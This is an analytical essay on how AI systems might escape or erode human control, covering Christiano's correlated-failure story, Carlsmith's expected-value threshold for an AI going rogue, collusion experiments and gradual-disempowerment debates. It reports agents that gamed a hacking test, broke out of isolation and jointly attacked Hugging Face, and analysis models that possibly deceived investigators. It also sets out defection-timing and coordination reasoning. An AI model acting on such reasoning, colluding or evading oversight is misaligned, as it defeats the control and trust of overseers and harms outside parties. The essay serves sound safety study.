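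Behaviour based on imitation is easy to overturn. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of research on people who learn by watching others. If the first few people obey a government, later people may reasonably ignore their own doubts and obey as well. Their obedience then adds no new information. A million obedient citizens may therefore provide little more evidence of the government's strength than the first few did, and one credible piece of news can outweigh all of that evidence.

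## Whether AI systems would defect together

If governments and companies hand most of the work of soldiers, police officers and clerks to AI systems, their power will depend on whether those systems keep obeying. In the second part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who expects takeoff to be slow, described how they might stop obeying. AI capability grows continuously in his story, but humans lose control suddenly.

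### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Developers train an AI by trying out a huge number of behaviours and keeping those that score well. Christiano worried that some of the behaviours they keep would be influence-seeking, meaning that the system tries to expand its own power over events. Such a system would score well because, like an ambitious employee, it would do good work to earn trust and responsibility. Developers therefore cannot tell from the scores whether a system shares their aims or is waiting for a better opportunity to gain power.

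Christiano did not know how common influence-seeking systems would be. Influence is useful for many goals, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target, so influence-seeking could be common. On the other hand, training changes a system in small steps, so it may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its scores. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would arise almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

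In Christiano's story, influence-seeking systems at first gain influence by providing good services and sensible advice. Occasionally one fails openly, for example when an automated company disappears with its customers' money. People understand the danger in general terms, but they don't know how large it is, and reducing it would be expensive. Eventually they depend so heavily on automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. From then on, influence-seeking systems give more weight to their influence after a collapse than to staying on good terms with existing institutions.

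Even if AI systems become no more capable, they could gain the power to do lasting damage by refusing to work. Suppose AI systems dispatch a country's food deliveries, shops and warehouses hold four weeks of stock, and the former human dispatchers could restore deliveries in two weeks. If the systems stopped obeying, people would face two weeks of disruption and then get rid of them. But as the former dispatchers retire, restoring deliveries would take three weeks, then four, then five. Once it takes longer than the stocks last, the systems could do lasting damage by refusing to work, even with the same software.

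Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or some other period when society was already vulnerable. A few systems would go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse. This would push other systems into conditions unlike those they had trained in, so they would fail too, and frightened people would also make mistakes. Part of this cascade requires no hostile intent, since badly designed systems can fail together. Unlike in an ordinary disaster, people would afterwards face many influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to remove.

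Control could also pass to AI systems without a catastrophe. In another of Christiano's examples, military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same kind of system.

Christiano stressed that any story this precise is very unlikely to come true in detail. He also said that his story assumes fairly broad deployment of AI, which is less likely the faster takeoff is. In a very fast takeoff, he expected the same basic problem to occur inside a single laboratory. A slower takeoff therefore gives people more time to prepare, but also to become dependent on AI.

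### When seeking power is rational for an AI

Christiano explained why an AI's incentives might change, but did not say when it would act on them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this in 2025, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He says an AI goes rogue if it seeks power in ways that people did not intend. In the cases that worry him most, the AI has to make plans and act on them, and care about consequences far enough ahead to use the power it gains. Going rogue also has to be its best option overall, by its own standards.

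Carlsmith expects companies to build AI that plans and looks ahead, because customers want systems that can run a project or a business. He is much less sure that such systems would find it worthwhile to go rogue. He thinks this depends on four factors:

- how satisfied the AI is with its best alternative to going rogue
- how much it values the power it would gain
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power
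- how much it dislikes trying and failing.

He illustrates them with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job and how much she wants the money, given that she would have to live abroad under a false name. It also depends on how she feels about lying and stealing and how much she fears being caught.

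Carlsmith describes these factors in words, but they lead to a simple formula if the AI chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Let *N* be the value it puts on not trying, *F* the value of trying and failing, and *S* the value of trying and succeeding, after subtracting its dislike of the steps involved. If *p* is its chance of success, trying is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Provided that it prefers success to failure, it will try if this is more than *N*, which means

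*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

With *N* = 60, *F* = 0 and *S* = 100, the AI goes rogue when its chance of success exceeds 0.6. If that chance starts at 0.40 and rises by two percentage points a month, the AI behaves as intended for ten months and goes rogue in the eleventh.

Different changes can move the cut-off by the same amount:

| Situation | *N* | *F* | *S* | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
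| Starting case | 60 | 0 | 100 | 0.60 |
| The AI is more satisfied with serving | 80 | 0 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Failure is worse for the AI | 60 | −100 | 100 | 0.80 |
| The AI has stronger objections to the steps involved | 60 | 0 | 75 | 0.80 |
| The AI expects its developers to replace it soon | 20 | 0 | 100 | 0.20 |

In the example, raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8 delays the defection by ten months. If the AI objects so strongly to lying or harming people that *S* falls below *N*, no chance of success is high enough for it to defect. Carlsmith thinks researchers have focused too much on two extremes: AI that people could trust with any amount of power, and safeguards that would hold however bad an AI's motives were. He points out that societies prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects a similar mixture to help with AI.

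As *p* approaches 1, it stops mattering how bad failure would be, and the condition becomes *S* > *N*. An AI that was certain to succeed would need only a slight preference for more power. It would probably also have many routes to power, including some it didn't object to. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting a takeover depends heavily on imagining such an AI. For a weaker AI, the details of its goals and abilities matter much more.

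The formula shows when trying becomes better than never trying, but an AI might do better still by waiting. Suppose its chance of success is 0.6 today and will be 0.9 in a year. Trying is then worth 60 today and 90 next year. The AI would wait unless it saw more than a one-in-three chance that its developers would first retrain or replace it, leaving it with nothing it valued. Developers who replaced their models often might provoke earlier attempts, which would be more likely to fail.

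These calculations assume that an AI has stable preferences and judges its chances well. Real systems may act impulsively, misjudge their position or never consider going rogue. Such errors would probably spread defections out over time, since some systems would act too early and others too late.

### Global vulnerability conditions

Carlsmith describes a "global vulnerability condition," in which humans keep their power only because they successfully restrict what AI systems can do, because the systems choose not to seize power, or both. The extreme case is a single AI that could take over the world. An AI that could break its developers' rules but had no serious chance of disempowering humanity would be a local problem, from which people could recover.

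Carlsmith distinguishes two ways several AI systems could disempower humanity together. In coordinated power-seeking, they help one another. For example, an AI meant to check another's work might approve conduct it recognises as dangerous. In uncoordinated power-seeking, each acts for itself. Company A's AI might go rogue, and when people turned to company B's AI for help, it might independently go rogue too. Coordinated defection, as used here, is broader than Carlsmith's coordinated power-seeking because it includes systems that respond to the same signal without helping one another.

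Coordinated and uncoordinated power-seeking both require more explanation than a takeover by one AI, because all the necessary systems have to be misaligned. If the systems coordinate, we also have to explain how they manage to cooperate and why they would want to, since each may get only a share of the power and might do better by making a deal with humans. If they don't coordinate, we have to explain why they all go rogue within a short period, since people could deal with each failure before the next if they came years apart.

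Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid creating one AI that can dominate everyone else, mainly because other powerful AI systems would help hold it in check. But people who rely on AI systems to restrain one another are vulnerable if those systems fail together. He expects some help from humans, ordinary software and AI that does not pursue long-term goals, and notes that defenders may sometimes have an advantage over more capable attackers. He still thinks the default path leads to a global vulnerability condition of some kind.

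Continuous progress makes a takeover by one AI less likely. But having many AI systems is safer than having one only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

### What could make defection simultaneous

Suppose each of 1,000 AI systems will defect once its chance of success reaches a certain cut-off, and that this chance starts at 20% for all of them and rises by two percentage points a month. If their cut-offs are spread evenly between 20% and 100%, about 25 systems will defect each month for 40 months. If they all have a cut-off of 60%, none will defect for 20 months, and then all of them will at once. The example leaves out the effect of each defection on the next. An early defector might make success more likely for the others, as in Granovetter's crowds, or it might alert people, who would then tighten their safeguards.

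AI systems could have similar cut-offs because many of them are copies of the same model. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that largely determine how it behaves. A company can run thousands of copies with the same weights, so the copies are likely to share any flaw. Carlsmith expects some of this correlation to persist between versions adapted for different tasks, between successive generations, and between models that different companies train in similar ways.

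Whether misalignment is correlated across companies could greatly affect the overall risk. If five companies' systems each had an independent 20% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all five were would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the companies all used the same method, so that either all of their systems were misaligned or none were, the chance would be 20%. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

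Misaligned systems still need some way to act at the same time. They might all respond to the same event, such as a war, a cyberattack, or news that a government is about to shut them down. One system could also find an opportunity and tell the rest. Systems that reason alike might reach the same conclusion from the same facts without communicating.

An AI's confidence that the others will act matters because its chance of success may depend on how many of them do. Suppose it would have a 5% chance of success alone and a 90% chance if all the others joined. If it acts only when its overall chance is at least 60%, it must be about 65% confident that they will join. Identical copies might reach that level easily, because each knows how it would respond in the same situation. Systems from rival companies would have less evidence about how the others would respond.

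### The AI factions imagined in 2023

In a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described scenarios he had discussed with people involved in Davidson's takeoff report. He particularly thanked Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI. AI agents were so limited at the time that Alexander considered his example, AutoGPT, barely an agent.

Kokotajlo imagined that companies would adapt a few large models to many uses. If they did this mainly by giving each copy different instructions, all copies of a model would share the deepest values it got from its original training. Perhaps three to ten companies could train such models. The natural factions would then be all the copies of OpenAI's model, all the copies of Anthropic's, and so on. Members of a faction would not need markets or votes among themselves, and the factions could make treaties as countries do. Humans would be at a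 disadvantage because they have billions of competing aims.

If companies trained each copy differently, so that an AI running a factory had different values from one directing traffic, factions would be smaller and humans would have more room to bargain. Alexander asked whether this diversity was worth promoting. Kokotajlo thought it might help a little, but only if a long chain of assumptions held.

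Alexander also considered a world in which misaligned AI systems had such varied goals that they benefited from keeping existing laws, which still gave humans some rights. Kokotajlo gave this about a 5% chance of working. Another scenario drew on European colonisation. Native leaders often saw that Europeans threatened their independence but still invited them into local wars, because a rival might do so first. Similarly, the United States and China might each use AI they did not fully trust.

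One proposal from these discussions was an amnesty. A government or company would promise a misaligned AI something it wanted, such as its own data centre, if it admitted to being misaligned. Researchers could then study what had gone wrong and recall other copies of the model. A believable offer raises *N* in the formula. If the AI valued the reward at 85, compared with the 60 it expected from serving, its cut-off would rise from 0.6 to 0.85. Kokotajlo worried most that humans might not keep the promise. An AI that expected them to break it would have no reason to come forward.

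### Objections to a joint defection

Matthew Barnett thinks AI systems are unlikely to unite against humans. He expects many competing projects, each adapting its models differently. He also argues that copies of a model need not share interests, since each may want power or resources for itself. Carlsmith accepts this point and compares such copies to clones of a selfish psychopath, who would have reason to fight one another despite having the same character.

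Some people think identical systems could solve this problem through decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An AI that knows its copies reason exactly as it does might conclude that they will make the same decision it does. Barnett replies that this misunderstands why coordination is difficult. Agents have to synchronise their communication and efforts without wasting too much of either, whatever decision theory they use, and large organisations find this hard.

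The strength of this reply depends on what the systems are trying to do. By reasoning alike, they might all reach the same decision about whether to act, but not agree on who should do which task or when. They would need little division of labour if they only had to stop obeying. They would need a great deal to run a power grid or an army for their own purposes afterwards, and a rational AI would consider this before defecting. Barnett's objection is therefore stronger against a well-organised takeover than against many systems ceasing to obey at once.

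Barnett also expects AI systems to get better at coordinating gradually, so he thinks people would notice the resulting harms before they became extreme and could pull back. But harm can still appear suddenly when coordination improves gradually. In the earlier example, an AI needed to be 65% confident that the others would join. If better coordination slowly raised its confidence from 40% to 70%, its behaviour would not change until it reached 65%. To notice the danger earlier, people would have to directly measure how well AI systems can coordinate, which they can at least attempt in experiments.

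An AI might also prefer trade to conflict. Barnett points out that fighting is wasteful and risky, and that a capable AI could become rich legally. He suggests giving AI systems legal rights so that they have less reason to rebel. This would raise *N*, and it could work well for systems that expect those rights to last. But a system that expects its developers to correct or replace it soon might think it has little time to use any advantage, and a large transfer of power would be hard to negotiate that quickly.

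The risk of failure could deter systems from defecting even if serving people did not satisfy them. An AI often cannot be sure that an opportunity is real rather than a test, and a failed attempt might lead its developers to delete every copy. A conspirator might also inform on the others. If each of 100 different systems had an independent 1% chance of informing, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Identical copies would be less likely to act differently from one another, though they still might if they had different information.

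The simplest objection is that AI systems may have no such goals. Carlsmith thinks companies could get much useful work from AI that does not plan far ahead, and that they have no strong commercial reason to build AI that cares about the unlimited future. Christiano admitted that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking. Without influence-seeking, the strategic part of his scenario fails, but many systems could still malfunction together under the same conditions.

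### Experiments on collusion and teamwork

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents act against the people they work for when they can cooperate with each other. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents shared tasks, such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients, in which each team was supposed to maximise a joint score. In one experiment, the researchers gave two members a private channel and measured whether the pair gained relative to the rest of the team.

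When nobody told the pair to collude, the results shifted in its favour for 11 of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence that models generally tend to collude unprompted. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to shift either way, 11 or more would shift towards the pair about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, the results shifted in its favour for 15 of the 19 models. A result at least that strong would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so most of these models could collude when given that instruction.

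Nakamura and colleagues also found that agents often planned to collude in their messages but then chose actions that did not help them do so. In some of the software tasks, colluding agents that tried to persuade their teammates did much worse than those that did not, because the colluders all tried to get the same job. This supports Barnett's view that coordination is hard even for agents with a common aim. Collusion fell significantly when the researchers audited the private channel.

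The experiment was very different from Christiano's scenario. The tasks were short and self-contained, nothing outside the simulation depended on them, and the agents had no chance to gain lasting power. The researchers also could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another way to communicate.

AI teams can fail together without colluding. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, all copies of the same model, in which one managed eight programmers. In one task, each single agent or team had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their two goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less.

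The researchers had made it impossible to meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and savings, and teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for the two least capable models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on another task.

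Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's job. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety.

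None of these agents was trying to gain power, and users often want agents to keep to their assigned task. But the result is relevant to Carlsmith's concern about relying on AI systems to check one another, because eight copies of a model may provide less protection than one if each assumes another will deal with the problem.

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

The closest thing to a coordinated defection so far happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events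 for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Many could not complete their task in the intended way because of accidental flaws in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated program would score their work. They also assumed that this program would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so much of their effort was unnecessary.

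On 11 July, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and shared it, the proportion of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. This increase did not require a more capable model. About 95% of those involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues found that they joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

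The 90% figure does not mean that nine in ten AI agents would join such an attack, because only a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched reached the message board, and those that did had often been looking for ways to cheat. The *Brief independent investigation* also quotes an agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they so readily accepted requests from one another.

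The incident provides mixed evidence on whether copies share interests. Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances of passing, solely to get information for the others. This counts against the idea that each copy looks after only itself. But the agents that organised these experiments often recruited others that had little to lose, because they had little time left or no hope of passing. One agent that had proposed a risky type of experiment cancelled its own version after deciding that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit to the group.

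The agents also coordinated better than one might expect from Barnett's objection, though far from perfectly. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks that could be traced back to a single agent. The group developed rules for who could change shared files and when others could object. But some agents overwrote one another's work, one accidentally impersonated another, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before taking a risky step. Wijk and colleagues thought the group had achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

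These findings are unusually uncertain. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records, so they delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They caught these copies making mistakes and could not rule out deliberate deception. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot.

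The incident was still far from the failure Christiano described. The agents were pursuing a test score, and investigators did not examine whether they would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. Society did not depend on the agents in a way that would have made them hard to switch off. Most of those on the message board stopped running early on 12 July, probably because of some outside process, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

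## Losing control gradually without seeing it

Hugging Face had good reason to notice the agents that attacked it. Control could also pass to AI systems through thousands of ordinary decisions, none of which looks like an attack. That shift would be gradual, as the argument from continuous progress predicts, but people might not see it because the figures they use to judge how things are going could keep improving.

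### Goals that are easy to measure

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a loss of control that doesn't require any AI to seek power. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and measure which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob judge whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because the answer can't be measured quickly. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than control over resources. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects AI to strengthen this tendency because it can try far more strategies than people can.

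Trying more strategies can be good or bad. Suppose a city scores each plan for reducing crime by the drop in reported crime. The score equals the plan's real benefit plus a measurement error, and both follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of one point. If officials try ten plans and keep the one with the best score, they can expect a score of about 2.2, half of it real benefit. If an AI tries a million, the expected score is about 6.9, again half of it real. The score of the AI's plan exaggerates the benefit by more, but the plan also makes the city safer than the officials' plan would.

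The result is different if a few plans corrupt the score. Suppose one plan in 10,000 makes crimes so hard to report that it scores 10 points with no real benefit. Ten attempts have a 0.1% chance of including such a plan. A million attempts will include about a hundred, and the AI will choose one because nothing else scores as well. The score rises from 6.9 to 10, while the real benefit drops from 3.4 to zero.

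Christiano imagines this happening across society. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Advisers convince investors who want to influence the world that they are doing so. For a while, people correct these problems by finding better measures. In the example, a survey of crime victims would expose the false figures, provided nobody also rewarded the AI for improving the survey's results. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people, so they hand this job to AI too, and train it on something else they can measure.

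Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. People would in fact get richer for a while, and the AI systems' actions might resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. Many people would sense a problem without knowing what to reform, and any country that slowed down would fall behind. Economic output could respond promptly in this scenario and reassure people, whereas in others it might respond too late to warn them.

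Some indicators are hard to fake for long, since people know whether they have food and whether their children are healthy. The story is more plausible where people can't check for themselves, such as whether a law does what its supporters claim. It also assumes that developers never learn to train AI to help with goals that are hard to measure, and Christiano presents it as what might happen in that case.

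### Orders that nobody carries out

In Christiano's other story, military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. The leaders still have formal authority, but they discover that they have lost effective control, and they may have lost it long before.

Until then, the forces had obeyed every order. If they would have carried out those orders anyway, their obedience shows nothing about which orders they would refuse, even though it would have seemed like good evidence of control. Suppose they would refuse only an order to shut down, and leaders have reason to give that order about once in ten years, at unpredictable times. The leaders would then take ten years, on average, to discover the problem.

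Officials could also keep their formal authority but lose actual control without anyone refusing an order. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections still take place and representatives approve whatever an algorithm recommends. Governments keep responding to visible emergencies but overlook the slower loss of human influence. No representative tries to reject a recommendation against opposition, so nobody learns whether representatives still can.

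*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could stay numerous and prosperous after losing any real say in where civilisation is going. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. A government that has stopped checking its AI's advice but could resume next month is not permanently disempowered.

### Why institutions serve people

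*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. According to the paper, this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

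Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and according to the paper, workers had received about 60% of its output for over a century. A café sells coffee because people have money to buy it, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, wages stop supporting this demand. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to companies that don't. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would make them easier to replace.

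States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens, and the same might be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. Even a dictatorship needs human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove this limit, and AI surveillance could help the government stop a protest before it grew.

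Culture has depended on people to spread it. A belief that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, a volatile personality calling itself Sydney appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data for later models, and people found that a few lines of text could make another company's model behave like Sydney. The personality did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

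The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people live well but have a shrinking share of influence. If output grows thirtyfold while the share that people control falls from 100% to 10%, they still have three times as much as before. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, and would be much harder to recognise as a problem.

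### How the three systems affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which a healthy state might correct a failing economy, or a healthy culture might correct a failing state, can also do damage. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes for decades.

Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost their job. This solves the immediate problem, but people come to depend on the government's payments just as it stops needing their taxes and so has less reason to serve them.

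*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a feedback loop that begins with culture. Changed values lead to different politics, which weakens economic rules. Weaker rules speed up the adoption of AI, which changes values further. The paper treats the effects of social media algorithms on politics as evidence that this loop has started, but researchers still disagree about how large those effects are, which weakens this evidence.

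Humanity can lose control without anyone planning it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes that humanity has no central authority and no agreed goals, so it can lose control through many local decisions that are each reasonable. No official is responsible for tracking the combined effect of those decisions.

### What critics dispute

Davidson, whose takeoff models appeared earlier, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He agreed that states might neglect citizens whose labour they didn't need, but doubted that all humans would lose power. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would own companies and computers, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned wages, competition between cheap copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. He argued that people would therefore still have most of the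 money and decide what culture to pay for, and that those running the state would keep control of it.

Kulveit answered that property protects its owners only while the state enforces their rights. Another participant added that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives on investments cannot. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit also objected that culture shapes what consumers want. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts whose owners have very little money but influence some very rich readers.

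Davidson found it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI to warn them. They would be few and would have strong reasons to cooperate. Kulveit thought governments would build AI that served institutions, because AI that served a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and citizens would fight that. Officials might then approve the institution's decisions only as a formality, just as the British tax authority still collects money in the king's name though kings long ago lost their say in how to spend it.

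A reader objected to the comparison with kings because Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave up most of their remaining powers knowing what had happened to these kings. This is a good objection to the idea that power slips away unnoticed, since the most important steps were violent and very public. It is a weaker objection to the idea that an office can keep its ceremonies after losing its power, because many of the later steps were peaceful.

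Davidson guessed that every human losing power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He found a version of this scenario with moderately misaligned AI more convincing than he had expected. In it, people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, and companies stop selling anything more truthful. But he thought this might not last, because millions of AI researchers would be working on the misalignment.

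In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complained that critics keep shifting the problem from one system to another. For example, they say the state will redistribute wealth if workers lose economic power, and democratic culture will protect people if the state needs its citizens less. Each answer is reasonable alone, but AI reduces the need for people in the economy, the state and culture at once. This is a fair criticism of anyone who examines only one system, but it doesn't answer Davidson's question of why three systems that start out fairly good would not help one another stay that way. The answer depends on whether AI weakens each system faster than the others can repair it, which nobody has measured.

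Davidson's objections matter less for most people than they first appear to. If a few hundred owners and officials keep control, nearly everyone else has still lost their influence, even though humanity has not lost control to AI. General prosperity could hide that shift too.

### Disempowerment spirals

Davidson also argued that people could respond better to a gradual problem because they would understand it as it developed. This argument fails if the problem damages people's ability to notice it, coordinate against it or act on their decisions. A problem that weakens any of these abilities has more room to grow and can then weaken them further, producing a disempowerment spiral.

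Organised crime can take over a city in this way. Suppose a gang would grow by 10% a month if the police did nothing. The police arrest 50 members a month, minus one for every 20 members the gang has, because a larger gang can frighten more witnesses. If *N* is the number of members, the monthly change is

0.1*N* − (50 − 0.05*N*) = 0.15*N* − 50.

The gang shrinks if it has fewer than about 333 members and grows if it has more. At that threshold the police are still making two-thirds of their original number of arrests. A gang of 340 will have only about 369 members a year later, which doesn't look like a crisis, but after 33 months the police will be making no arrests. A modest increase in police numbers at the start would have prevented this.

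AI could weaken all three abilities together. People might rely on it for the news and analysis they would need to notice that something was wrong. Political movements might find it harder to organise if AI systems produced most of what their members read. Governments might lack staff who could carry out a decision without AI. Each loss would make the others harder to reverse, so the losses could become permanent while most institutions still seemed to work.

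The calculation also shows that not every threat leads to a spiral. If the gang had less effect on witnesses, the threshold would be higher. If its growth alarmed voters and they demanded more police, the stronger response would work against the spiral, and there might be no threshold.

### Harms that build up before a collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which a powerful AI system abruptly causes disaster, from accumulative risks, in which many lesser harms weaken economic and political systems until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main scenario as a combination of manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights.

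People could see nearly all of these harms, and might report each fraud, cyberattack and wave of redundancies, without realising how much resilience society had lost. Suppose a cyberattack closes a country's banks for a week. The country could probably cope if it still had trusted officials and cash in circulation, but might not if it had lost both. Afterwards, many people would blame the attack alone, though a similar one ten years earlier had done little lasting damage.

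Kasirzadeh's scenario should give people more warning than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where services may improve throughout. It also combines a gradual cause with a sudden effect, so people watching for a collapse would see nothing until the end. They might see the country weakening earlier if they measured how long it took to recover from each shock.

### Why people would fail to respond

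In a very fast takeover, people have no time to respond. A scenario with a slower takeover needs a reason why people keep using dangerous systems for years, often after something has gone wrong. The table compares seven well-known scenarios, including several by Christiano, Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Andrew Critch.

| Scenario | Why people don't stop it |
|---|---|
| One system suddenly becomes superintelligent | They have no time |
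| Several systems do so over a few months | They gain a lot at first, and soon depend on the systems |
| AI pursues measurable goals | Life seems good, and few failures are obvious |
| AI learns to make the world look good to its overseers | They fix each failure and trust the repair |
| Automated companies form a self-sustaining "production web" | The profits outweigh even obvious damage |
| Influence-seeking systems defect together | Competition keeps the systems in use until it is too late |
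| One project gets far ahead | Its rivals can no longer compete with it |

The more obvious the harm from AI, the stronger the commercial pressure must be to keep people using it. The pressure would have to be extreme in the production web, where governments watch companies use up the resources people live on and still fail to stop them. Christiano's story of measurable goals requires only the usual reluctance to give up something profitable, because the harm is hard to see. That makes the less visible scenarios more plausible in one respect, but also harder to test.

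Countries have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, because the danger was immediate and its cause was clear. They have been much slower to limit greenhouse gases, whose harm arrives decades later and falls mostly on other people. A gradual loss of control to AI would probably look more like climate change, since the benefits come first and it is hard to say who is to blame. It may also be harder to track, because control cannot be measured as directly as temperature.

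### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios leave out politics. In his reading, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that makes them better. People have repeatedly organised against technological change. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. The skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better at organising than earlier workers. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI differently, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

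Even failed resistance would make a gradual shift easier to see. But people usually protest about losses they can identify, such as jobs, and governments can often satisfy them with money. Workers who accepted a generous income in return for automation would settle their complaint without regaining any influence. The machine-breakers also had little lasting effect on the use of machines. Jedlička's argument is therefore better evidence that the transition would be turbulent than that people would keep control. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause an abrupt social break before the technology arrives.

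In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but at a pace set by people and organisations. They expect use to lag decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect organisational change to set the pace. They describe institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and want society's resilience to become central to managing AI's risks.

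If Kapoor and colleagues are right that adoption will be slow, people will have years to study each use of AI before they depend on it. That is strong evidence against a sudden loss of control, but weaker evidence against an unnoticed one. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires institutions to keep changing in the same direction, but not to change quickly. A hospital that takes twenty years to stop training people for a job may still be unable to go back. Slow adoption helps most if people use the time to decide which abilities they want to keep, and the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues call for could include making those decisions.

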